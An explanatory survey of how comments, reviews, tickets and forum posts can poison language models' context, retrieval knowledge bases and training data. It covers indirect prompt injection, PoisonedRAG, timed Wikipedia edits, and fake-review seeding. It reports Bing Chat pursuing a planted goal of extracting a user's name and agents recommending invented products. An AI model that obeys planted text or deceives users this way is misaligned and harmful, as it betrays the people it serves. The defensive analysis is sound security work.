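# User-Generated Content as a Route for Poisoning Language Models' Context and Knowledge Bases

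## How text written by strangers reaches a language model

User-generated content is text on a service that comes from its visitors or customers rather than its operator. It includes comments, product reviews, forum posts, support tickets, ratings and suggested edits. Most services accept it from anyone who opens an account. Its audience used to be other people and search engines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read it too. A model may use a forum thread to answer a question about vacuum cleaners, and a model that helps a company's support staff works from whatever customers write in.

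A stranger who can write such text has some influence over what the model produces for somebody else. The text may contain a false claim that the model repeats as fact. Security researchers use the term *knowledge poisoning* for adding text to a source so that a system gives a false or slanted answer. The text may also contain instructions that the model carries out while working for another person. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2023 and named it *indirect prompt injection*. The harm ranges from a bad restaurant tip to leaked private data, and it depends heavily on which system reads the text and what it is allowed to do.

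In an invented example, a shop that sells coffee machines runs an online help centre. Customers can comment on each article, rate whether it was helpful, and open support tickets. One AI feature answers customers' questions on the help-centre page, and another reads incoming tickets and drafts replies for the staff.

### One sequence of text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The text it is given to work from is its *context*. For the shop's help-centre assistant, the context includes the shop's own instructions (be polite, discuss only our products), passages the software has fetched from the help centre, and the customer's question. The software joins these into a single sequence before the model processes them.

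*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. System instructions outrank user instructions, and the model should treat tool output, such as a fetched web page, as information and never as orders.

In practice, models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, using identical web text under five different role labels so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. Changing the conversation's labels made almost no difference to the results. The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with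 no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing user input to the database through a channel whose contents it never runs as commands. A language model has no such channel, because everything it receives feeds the same prediction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Marking untrusted text as data can make an attack harder, but the post advises developers to rely more on conventional software safeguards that limit what the system can do.

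### How a comment gets into an answer

A general-purpose model has no reliable knowledge of one shop's repair policy. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) supplies the missing information. Software fetches relevant passages from the web or from a *knowledge base* (a searchable store of documents), and the model then writes its answer from them. In the coffee shop's case, the process works as follows.

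1. The software collects the documents. Here these are the shop's articles and the comments under them.
2. It splits them into short passages, usually called chunks.
3. It indexes the chunks. A common method converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
4. When a customer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and searches for the chunks that lie closest to it.
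5. It inserts the best few into the model's context, next to the shop's instructions and the question.
6. The model writes an answer, sometimes with links to the passages it used.

Someone could post a comment under the article on repairs that falsely gives their own phone number as the shop's repair line. When a customer asks how to get a machine fixed, the search is likely to select the comment because it is about repairs, and the model may then give out the number. The comment appeared under a stranger's username on the page, but the answer presents the number as information from the shop unless the software keeps the author's name with the comment and shows it.

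Commercial products differ on whether this can happen. Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, includes comments in its help-centre search. New content usually becomes searchable within minutes, and a match in a comment counts for as much as a match in the body of the article. In a separate feature, a model writes answers from the top matching articles and community posts, according to Zendesk's *How does AI generative search choose which article to pull information from*, but the company does not name comments as a source. The coffee shop example therefore assumes that comments reach the model. Generative search uses community posts automatically, but Zendesk's *Can AI agents search for answers outside of my help center* explains that the company's chat assistants can use them only if staff extract the content by hand.

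A "was this helpful?" vote can influence a model's answers even though it contains no words and need never enter the model's context. Zendesk ranks an article higher in help-centre search when a larger share of voters found it helpful. If the shop's assistant uses a similar ranking, a person with many accounts could lift an outdated article above the current one, making the model more likely to answer from the outdated text. Some systems also learn directly from approval. The business-software company The Access Group says in its *Access Digital Assistant AI FAQ* that its support assistant learns from past conversations, and that when no staff member took part, it uses the customer's own confirmation, such as a thumbs-up. *Feedback poisoning* means giving such a system dishonest ratings or corrections so that it changes for all its users.

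Sources vary greatly in how easily an attacker can write to them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) contrasts the usual RAG system with systems that run many live web searches and compile a report. The usual knowledge base has known sources and few people who can edit it, so an attacker must first find a way in, whereas anybody can write on Reddit or Wikipedia. The coffee shop falls between the two because it owns its knowledge base but lets customers add to it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) treats reviews and support tickets as legitimate channels of this kind, which an outside attacker can use without breaking in.

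*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 studies of attacks on RAG systems. In 42 of them, the attacker starts by poisoning the stored material, before any search takes place.

### What a ticket can set in motion

The help-centre assistant can only write answers. An *agent* is a language model that can also use tools, for example to query a database, send a message or run code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the context for the model's next step. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that these results typically carry no explicit mark of how far the agent should trust them.

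The shop's ticket assistant is a limited agent modelled on Zendesk's auto assist. *About auto assist* describes a language model that reads customers' tickets and suggests replies and actions to support staff. The actions can include checking an order or changing records in the company's internal systems. With one minor exception, the model may suggest only actions that the company has written into its procedures. A member of staff approves each reply before the customer receives it. Administrators can also let the model use internal articles, so its replies may contain information from material that the customer could not open.

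Administrators can exempt an action from staff approval by marking it as pre-approved, and the assistant then performs it without asking anyone. Zendesk warns customers that this feature carries "some risk". This is how the product normally works, and it does not show that the assistant would obey a planted instruction. If it did, however, it could perform pre-approved actions without a person checking them first.

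A stranger might open a ticket at the coffee shop to make the assistant look up another customer's order and include the delivery address in its reply. If the assistant can look up only the orders of the person who wrote in, the attempt fails whatever the model does. If it can look up any order but staff approve the reply, an attentive employee may notice the wrong address. If both the lookup and the reply are automatic, the assistant sends the address before anyone can check it. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

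The shop invited customers to describe their problems and never meant to give the stranger that access. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct somebody's agent. Chu describes the intended order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment, which covers fetched pages and other outside material. According to Chu, most agents implicitly trust that outside material far more than its place at the bottom warrants.

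### Instructions and false claims

The planted ticket succeeds only if the model treats a stranger's words as an order. The planted comment with the false phone number contains no order, and it succeeds if the model does its normal job of finding relevant text and reporting what it states. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of knowledge-base poisoning, makes the same distinction. Its planted text consists of false statements meant to get the attacker's claim into a factual answer. The two categories can overlap, since an attacker may put instructions into a knowledge base to slant the model's answers.

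Zhang and colleagues added a twelve-word recommendation for an invented restaurant to the search-result summary of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. They made the change only inside their test system, so nobody else saw it. The recommendation read like an ordinary tip for diners and did not address the model. A research agent looking for Mexican restaurants then listed the invented one as highly recommended, alongside real ones, and cited the thread.

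False claims are hard to screen out because they look ordinary. An instruction to an AI system looks out of place under an article about coffee machines, so a filter has some chance of noticing it. But a wrong phone number for a shop looks like a right one, and spotting it requires knowing something about the shop. Xu and colleagues see a general mismatch, because many defences are designed to detect text that stands out, while much planted text is fluent and fits the collection around it.

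False claims can also do harm. The false phone number in the help-centre assistant's answer does damage only if a customer believes it and calls, but an agent can act on a false claim directly. An assistant with permission to grant refunds may grant one for a ticket that falsely reports a broken machine, even though the model follows the shop's rules throughout. Human staff fall for the same story, but an automated system can process many such tickets an hour.

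### Where the text ends up

Text from a customer can affect one answer or remain in the system for years. It may enter the context for a single answer, stay in a store that the system searches again, or influence the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

| Destination | How long the effect lasts | Whom it can reach | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
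| Context of an answer | One answer, or the rest of the conversation | The person asking, and anyone whom an agent's actions affect | Start a new conversation; completed actions need separate repair |
| Knowledge base or saved memory | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry | Everyone whose question retrieves the entry; for a personal memory, one user | Find and delete the entry and any copies |
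| Model weights | As long as the model stays in use | Potentially every user of the model | Retrain or replace the model; further training may not be enough |

An AI assistant may reuse text from a support ticket after the ticket is closed, even though tickets seem the most short-lived of the three kinds of customer input. When no suitable procedure or help article exists, Zendesk's assistant may draw on similar solved tickets to write its next replies. Zendesk (2025) also introduced a tool that analyses the last 30 days of tickets and drafts a help centre of up to 40 articles, which staff can edit before publishing. The tool looks for common problems, so one odd ticket would probably not affect the drafts, but a batch of tickets making the same false claim might. The claim could then move from private messages into a public article under the shop's name.

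A chat assistant can keep using a post after it has been deleted. Zendesk's assistants search the current version of a company's own help centre, but they search outside sources as they stood at the last synchronisation, which usually happens every 24 hours, according to Zendesk's *Importing knowledge sources for an advanced AI agent*. If a moderator removes a false post from a connected outside forum at noon, the assistant may keep using it until the next day. To stop this sooner, an administrator can disconnect the whole forum, but the assistant then loses the forum's good posts too.

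Saved memory is harder to clean. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a false statement in a ticket can become one of those notes. Chu points out that saving the note looks like a normal write and using it weeks later looks like a normal read. No single session contains both, so an investigator has to compare records across sessions.

Strangers' text is hardest to deal with once it has been trained into a model's weights. Model developers train on very large collections of public web text, which include forums and comment threads. *ToxicRAG* notes that poisoning a knowledge base can change answers without retraining, while poisoned training data changes the model itself. After training there is no stored comment to look up, and Chu observes that the text leaves no trail in an agent's memory records. A planted behaviour may also stay hidden until a particular cue triggers it. Chu cites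 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

Any one comment is a tiny part of a training collection and may well have no effect on the model. The coffee shop can delete the comment about the repair line and rebuild its own index the same afternoon, but it cannot undo any effect the comment had on a model that another company trained on last year's copy of the page.

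## 2005 to 2023: From comment spam to instructions hidden in text

Website operators had been dealing with hostile comments for years before language models began to read them. They worried mainly that comments could mislead search engines or hijack other visitors' browsers. Engineers developed technical defenses against both, but these do little to protect a language model because they depend on features of links and code that ordinary prose lacks.

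### Links meant for search engines

Search engines treat a link as a kind of endorsement, so sites with many incoming links tend to rank higher. Blog comments let anyone create such links for free, and it matters little whether readers click them. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) describes how people posted links to their own sites, such as discount pharmacies, under strangers' blog posts to raise those sites in the rankings.

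Google's remedy was for blog software to add the attribute "nofollow" to every link that a visitor created. Google would give those links no credit when it ranked websites, so a spammer could still post a comment but would gain nothing from it in search. The attribute did not count against the blog. Hicks (2005), in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*, reported that Microsoft's MSN, Yahoo and the blog-software company Six Apart backed the scheme from the start.

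The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the plan as a way to fight the economics of comment spam, but in *rel="nofollow"* (2005) he also passed on Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on anyway, hoping to hit an undefended site. Spam was still a problem in January 2019, when Google closed the comments on its own blog for webmasters. Google explained that most of the comments were off-topic or outright spam, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*.

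Another complaint about "nofollow" was that it also took credit away from good links. In *More Spam To Follow* (2005), Eric Meyer suggested keeping it on a comment's links for a probation period of a week or two, then removing it, so that honest links would eventually count but spam the blogger had deleted by then would not. Meyer recognized that this would only work on blogs where somebody looked after the comments, and those blogs had suffered least from spam.

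Google (2019) later added a separate "ugc" attribute for links in user-generated content. It also began to treat all such labels as hints rather than orders to ignore the link, because the words in a link help describe the page it points to and the overall pattern of links helps reveal manipulation. The "ugc" label is a simple form of provenance, since it records that a visitor created the link. But it applies only to links, so it would not mark a false repair number posted without one in a comment on the coffee shop's help centre. Software that converts the page to plain text for a model may also drop the label.

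### Scripts meant for other people's browsers

A web page can contain code as well as text. If a site copies a comment containing a script into its page unchanged, the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Security engineers call this *stored cross-site scripting*. The browser treats the script as the site's own, so the script can read what the visitor sees there and act through the visitor's account. The CERT Coordination Center (2000), which publishes warnings about security flaws, noted that discussion sites had long guarded against hostile code in messages, and that most refused it or made it harmless before displaying it. The center had no reports then of anyone exploiting the wider flaw.

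The best-known case came five years later on MySpace, then the most popular social network. Members could edit their own profile pages, which other members' browsers would load. On October 4, 2005, a member called Samy put a script in his profile. When a logged-in member viewed a profile containing the script, it used that member's account to add Samy as a friend, name him as a hero and copy itself into the member's own profile. It altered more than a million profiles within a day, according to *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007), and MySpace had to shut down the site to stop it. Grossman compares this with the Code Red worm of 2001, which infected about 359,000 computers in its first day. Samy's script did little harm beyond embarrassment, but it could have done most things that a logged-in member could do.

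MySpace had tried to recognise and block dangerous input, and Samy found ways around the filter. A more reliable defence is *escaping*, also called output encoding. HTML, the language of web pages, reserves a few characters for its own use, including the left angle bracket that opens every tag, even the one that begins a script. Before putting a comment on the page, the site replaces each left angle bracket with a short code that the browser displays as a left angle bracket. The comment then appears exactly as it was typed, and the browser doesn't treat any of it as a tag.

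Escaping works because HTML has fixed rules for where text ends and a tag begins, and every browser follows them. A programmer can therefore ensure that a comment remains text whatever the commenter wrote, without guessing who is malicious.

The method is known, but applying it correctly takes care. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from an organisation that publishes security advice for developers, explains that the right encoding depends on where the text will appear. A comment in the body of a page needs different treatment from one inside a web address or a script, and in a few places no encoding makes it safe. A site that lets users format their text cannot escape everything without breaking the formatting, so it has to use a sanitiser, which removes dangerous tags and keeps the rest. Developers must keep updating sanitisers as people find ways past them.

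### A chatbot that learned from strangers

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and the bot's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports. Within 24 hours, Twitter users had it posting racist and sexist abuse by sending hostile messages that contained no code to escape, and Microsoft took it offline.

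Microsoft's chatbot Tay looks like an early case of strangers corrupting a system through what it learned from them, but the mechanism is uncertain. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes it as such a case, explaining that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversation. Microsoft said users had exploited a vulnerability, but Lee, in *Tay*, a BBC report on the company's apology, pointed out that Microsoft did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was. Tay may have learned abusive language from earlier conversations, which would be feedback poisoning, or it may have reproduced what people were sending it at that moment, which would not.

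### Why prose cannot be escaped

Suppose the coffee shop's help centre escapes every comment correctly, so that no comment can run a script in a customer's browser. The shop's assistant still receives the same words a human reader would see, so a comment can still contain a planted instruction.

English has no character that marks the start of an instruction. A help centre also contains many legitimate instructions, such as "hold the steam button for ten seconds", which the assistant should pass on to the customer. A program cannot detect attempts to direct the model by looking for particular characters, because whether a sentence is such an attempt depends on what it means, whom it addresses and whether its author has any right to instruct the model.

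A browser can also display a comment without understanding it, whereas a model has to process the comment's meaning to summarise it or answer from it. Any change that stopped the words from influencing the model would therefore make them useless as information. Developers put markers around outside text, but no fixed rule forces the model to respect them, and the role-label experiments by Ye and colleagues show how weak such markers can be.

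### What Greshake and colleagues tested

By early 2023 people knew that a user could get a chatbot to ignore its instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered an innocent user whose chatbot reads material that someone else has tampered with. They tried this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, on three kinds of system.

The first was a set of mock applications that the researchers built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. These had tools for searching, handling email and saving notes, but every tool returned prepared content and none connected to a real service. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Users could open Bing Chat in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it read the page they had open. The researchers opened pages stored on their own computers, with instructions in an HTML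 comment (a note in a page's source that browsers do not display, unrelated to the comments readers post). The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

| System | Where the researchers put the instructions | What the system could do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat in the browser sidebar | Local web pages | Read the page, search the web, write answers with links | It tried to extract the user's name, promoted fraudulent links and gave false or slanted summaries |
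| Mock email assistant | An incoming email | Read mail and the address book, send mail | It forwarded the instructions to the user's contacts |
| Mock assistant with saved notes | Material it read in one session | Save notes and read them later | After a reset it behaved normally, until it read its notes and followed the instructions again |
| GitHub Copilot | A comment in a software package's code | Suggest code | The attack worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs |

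In the test with the user's name, the planted text gave Bing Chat a goal but did not specify how to reach it. The chatbot answered a question about the weather, asked about the user's plans and job, and, when the user said they were a journalist, asked whether they wrote under their real name. It could keep pursuing the goal over several turns if the user did not answer at first. At that time, Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known kind of forbidden prompt, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a page, evidently because Microsoft's filter did not check the text the chatbot read.

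These demonstrations showed that outside text could steer a real commercial chatbot, but they did not involve user-generated content on a live website. Greshake and colleagues named social media posts as a likely carrier and argued that a search engine could deliver planted text to a chatbot, as the sidebar had. They chose not to test this on Bing Chat because other people's searches could also have found the text. Their closest test was a mock search in which the assistant fetched an altered copy of Wikipedia's article on Albert Einstein and followed an instruction hidden in its source. They also cited anecdotes of people who had put instructions to chatbots on their personal web pages.

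The paper gives no success rates either. The researchers reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, but they left proper measurement to others because the outcome of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and how convincing the answers are. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, so they based their warnings about assistants that can read private documents on the mock applications. Later work had to establish whether a stranger's comment is enough for such an attack to succeed.

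Greshake and colleagues considered several possible defences and found a problem with each. A filter could remove instructions from fetched text before the main model reads it, but a simple filter may miss a disguised instruction, and a model capable enough to understand the disguise may also be capable of obeying the instruction. A supervising model that never reads the fetched text avoids this problem and might catch an obvious scam in the answer. But it could not tell whether a summary was false, because it would not have the source to compare it with.

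### Wikipedia edits that outlive their removal

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, which gives it some protection that a filter cannot. A chatbot that reads the live page after a correction gets the corrected text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explained that the correction may not reach training data. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so developers train on the periodic snapshots it offers instead. If a bad edit is on the page when the snapshot software copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page three minutes later.

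The timing of the copying was predictable, which mattered because an edit made at a random time would rarely coincide with it. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could use public records to estimate when it would reach a given article. This involved two estimates, each usually accurate to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about half of the reversions of bad edits came within five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour.

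To estimate the share of articles at risk, the researchers considered whether a single, well-timed edit to each article would come before the software copied the page, and whether it would still be there when that happened. They used the least favourable end of their uncertainty for each condition and averaged the results over all articles, which gave 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Repeating the analysis for 35 other languages gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

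The 6.5% figure estimates what an attacker could achieve under favourable conditions. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they acknowledged that bans and limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below that share. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. They considered the figure worrying because earlier attacks had needed to alter far less of the training data, sometimes 0.01% or less, though the main work they compared it with concerned models trained on images and captions. They did not train a language model on altered articles in this part of the study, so it shows how false text could get into the training data but not how that text would affect a model.

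They proposed two remedies and notified Wikipedia of both:

- **Copy the articles in random order.** An attacker could no longer tell when the software would reach a particular page. With the order spread over 24 hours and an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, the researchers calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles, provided that the attacker did not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.
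- **Hold the snapshot back before release.** Wikipedia would wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and only then publish. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Like Meyer's probation period for links, the second remedy depends on someone noticing the bad text in time. It would give less protection to rarely visited articles, languages with few moderators, and articles whose false statements look plausible to the people checking them.

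### Whether a boundary can be built

David C's comparison with SQL injection, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also applies to stored cross-site scripting, because defences against both attacks enforce a distinction the system already makes between data and instructions. Researchers are trying to give language models such a distinction by detecting attacks, marking outside text as data, or training models to prioritise proper instructions. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. MySpace's filter had a similar problem with code, even though code allows fewer variations.

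David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked by someone with little authority into using its own greater authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but a language model remains confusable, so he advises against using one where the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

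Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and David C's larger worry is that this could lead to a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and while few of those sites were protected. Better defaults have since made the flaw rare.

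People can tell orders from other text without a grammar. A clerk who opens a letter demanding a refund knows that the demand comes from a customer and not the boss, and training may teach models to make the same distinction more reliably. David C allows for this improvement. But training only makes models less likely to obey a stranger, whereas correct escaping rules out a whole class of attack in advance. This matters when an attacker can keep rewording a comment until one version works. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop false claims such as the fake repair number.

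Later official advice is similar. In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents, which NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces. Information Security Buzz reported that the guidance lists prompt injection among the risks of connecting models to tools, memory and outside data. In August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim guidance. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that it called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight access control. Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) notes that it also told organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. The NCSC plans to replace the interim text with formal guidance.

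## 2024 to 2026: Forum posts and comments taken as facts

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Somebody who searched for help with cheese sliding off a pizza got advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. According to Fortune (2024), the advice seems to have come from a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. The user was not trying to poison the results. Google's software found text that matched the search, and the model repeated it as advice.

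Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, explained that the feature is built to show only information that top web results back up. Google said it therefore seldom invents things, and usually goes wrong when it misreads a query or a page, or when little good material exists. For example, one of the only pages to discuss how many rocks a person should eat was satire on a geological software company's website, and a search result can't confirm that a page's author was serious.

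Google made more than a dozen changes. It cut back on satire and humour, improved its detection of nonsensical queries, and limited user-generated content in answers that "could offer misleading advice". It continued to use forums, which it called a frequent source of authentic first-hand information. The post included no figure for how much forum text the answers used before or after the changes. Google said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, but accepted that the glue answer was real.

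### Why answer engines use forums

Reddit sells access to its posts. Google had agreed to pay the company $60 million, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* (Fucksmith is the user who posted the joke), and the Daily Dot reported that OpenAI signed a similar deal the week before the glue answer spread. Search ranking is a more direct explanation for that answer than these deals, which may not explain it. AI Overviews work from search results, whereas press reports described the Google deal as a licence to train models. Digital Trends noted at the time that Reddit and other forum posts had been appearing much higher in Google's results.

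Forums also contain information that is hard to find elsewhere. Owners of a coffee machine will mention that it starts to leak after two years, which the manufacturer is unlikely to say on its website. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-content platforms for one research agent, its reports lost two of their roughly 15 citations. The reports' average score from an automated grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers cautioned that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, so they might not fall when reports lose first-hand detail.

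Estimates of how much answer engines rely on forums vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the searches of 900 American adults. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations from three chatbots. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared Reddit's AI search with general-purpose models. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) used data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations.

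| System | Period | Share of citations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI summaries | March 2025 | Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together: 15% | Pew Research Center |
| Gemini | June to September 2026 | Reddit: 13% | *What Drives AI Citations?* |
| ChatGPT Search | July 18 to August 7, 2026 | Reddit: 3.83% | Axios |
| ChatGPT Search | Mid-August 2026 | Reddit: 0.52% | Axios |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | Published September 2026 | Reddit: 0.4% | *The Wisdom of the Loudest* |
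| Gemini Deep Research | Published 2026 | Eight user-content platforms: 12.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Published 2026 | Eight user-content platforms: 0.4% | Zhang and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from differences between companies. In the 2026 measurements, Google's Gemini cites forums often and OpenAI's systems rarely do. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations were to providers' own websites. The topic matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that questions about cancelling a subscription repeatedly led research agents to the same forum pages, while questions about weight-loss supplements almost never did.

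The figures can also change quickly. In Search Engine Land, an executive at the marketing agency Tinuiti reported that Reddit's share of citations across seven AI platforms grew by at least 73% between October 2025 and January 2026. Promptwatch later reported the August drop in ChatGPT Search, but called it provisional because it could not rule out a fault in its data collection. Citation counts are an imperfect guide to influence. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Huang and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews cited social media but used relatively little of it in their text.

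### Five passages in a context of five

The glue answer was an accident, but *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how reliably an attacker could deliberately cause such an error in a system that answers from a knowledge base. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds a few passages to the knowledge base.

The software gives the model the *k* passages that best match the question. A planted passage has to meet two conditions:

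- **Retrieval:** it must rank among the top *k* for the question.
- **Generation:** the model must give the attacker's answer when it works from the passage.

Poisoned text must both resemble the question and supply the attacker's answer. In one comparison, text that matched the question but supplied no false answer filled the model's context, yet the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When the text was designed to force a particular answer but was unlike the question, it never reached the model, and the rate was 2%.

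In the main experiments, *k* was five and the researchers planted five passages for each question. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets, all with short factual answers. The results below are for attacks on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, by an attacker who could not inspect the database, the search model or the language model.

| Dataset | Genuine passages in the knowledge base | Share of the five places that planted passages took | Attack success rate |
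|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

A large knowledge base offers little protection because most of its passages are unrelated to any given question. A planted passage about OpenAI's chief executive competes only with other passages that resemble the question, and there may be only a few of those. If all five planted passages match the question better than the genuine ones do, they fill all five places in the retrieved results, and the model is not given the correct answer.

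The coffee shop's help centre could have the same problem. Suppose five comments give the false repair number, and each resembles a customer's question more closely than the shop's own article does. An assistant that reads only the five closest matches would miss the article and find what appear to be five separate sources in agreement, even if one person wrote all the comments.

Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often as the number of retrieved passages, *k*, rose. When *k* exceeds the number of planted passages, genuine ones fill the remaining places. The attack was also less successful against an agent that could search several times before answering, but it still worked on 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the dataset. Rewording the customer's question before the search helped less, leaving success rates of 79% to 93%.

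These results assume that the attacker knows roughly what people will ask and can add five passages for each question, though few outsiders can write to a private or curated collection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) finds that PoisonedRAG also works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. This makes the attack much harder on a subject that many pages cover correctly than on a shop's repair number, which may appear in a single article.

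### One altered page on the open web

An attacker who plants text on the open web cannot be sure that a search engine will return it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three open research agents and 176 questions on 11 topics. For each topic, they took one page of user-generated content that the agent's searches often returned and added about 13 words promoting something invented. As in the restaurant example, they altered only what the agent received, not the live page.

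The altered page reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, the final report named the invented product or service 38% to 51% of the time. Across all runs, including those where the page never appeared, the rate was 22% to 37%. The researchers then gave the agents whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts, with a longer planted passage at the end of up to three threads per topic. The rate was 18% to 31%, even though the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

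Some claims were easier to plant than others. After receiving the altered page, two of the three agents included an invented roadside-assistance company in most of their reports, but no agent included an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30% of its reports. All three agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the exact rates may not hold for current products. The researchers could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without posting false material publicly.

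Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 newer models on recommendations for 225 kinds of purchase. They saved real search results, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the leading real brand in selected pages with an invented one. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. Larger or more expensive models were not necessarily safer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

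A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but had an effect of only 1% to 4% when it ranked anywhere from second to tenth. The first-ranked page is often one that strangers can write on. In Luo and Chen's searches, user-generated content held first place for 52% of queries, about twice its share at any other rank.

A model's existing knowledge offers some protection. Averaged over the 12 models, the invented brand succeeded in 23% of cases for phones and computers, where the real brands are famous, and in 82% for restaurants. People also most need advice from strangers when they want local or specialised recommendations. Luo and Chen rewrote pages that already ranked well, so their figures measure what happens after a false page reaches the top and don't account for the work of getting it there.

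### Seeding forums and reviews for money

Companies now sell that work, which marketers call *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) or *AI-engine optimisation* (AEO). Much of it is writing clear pages about real products, but some sellers also place fake reviews and posts where AI systems are likely to find them.

The best public demonstration comes from China. For a March 2026 consumer-rights programme, reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV watched an industry insider invent a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used commercial GEO software to produce more than ten fake articles about it, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot recommended the wristband within hours, and several did three days later.

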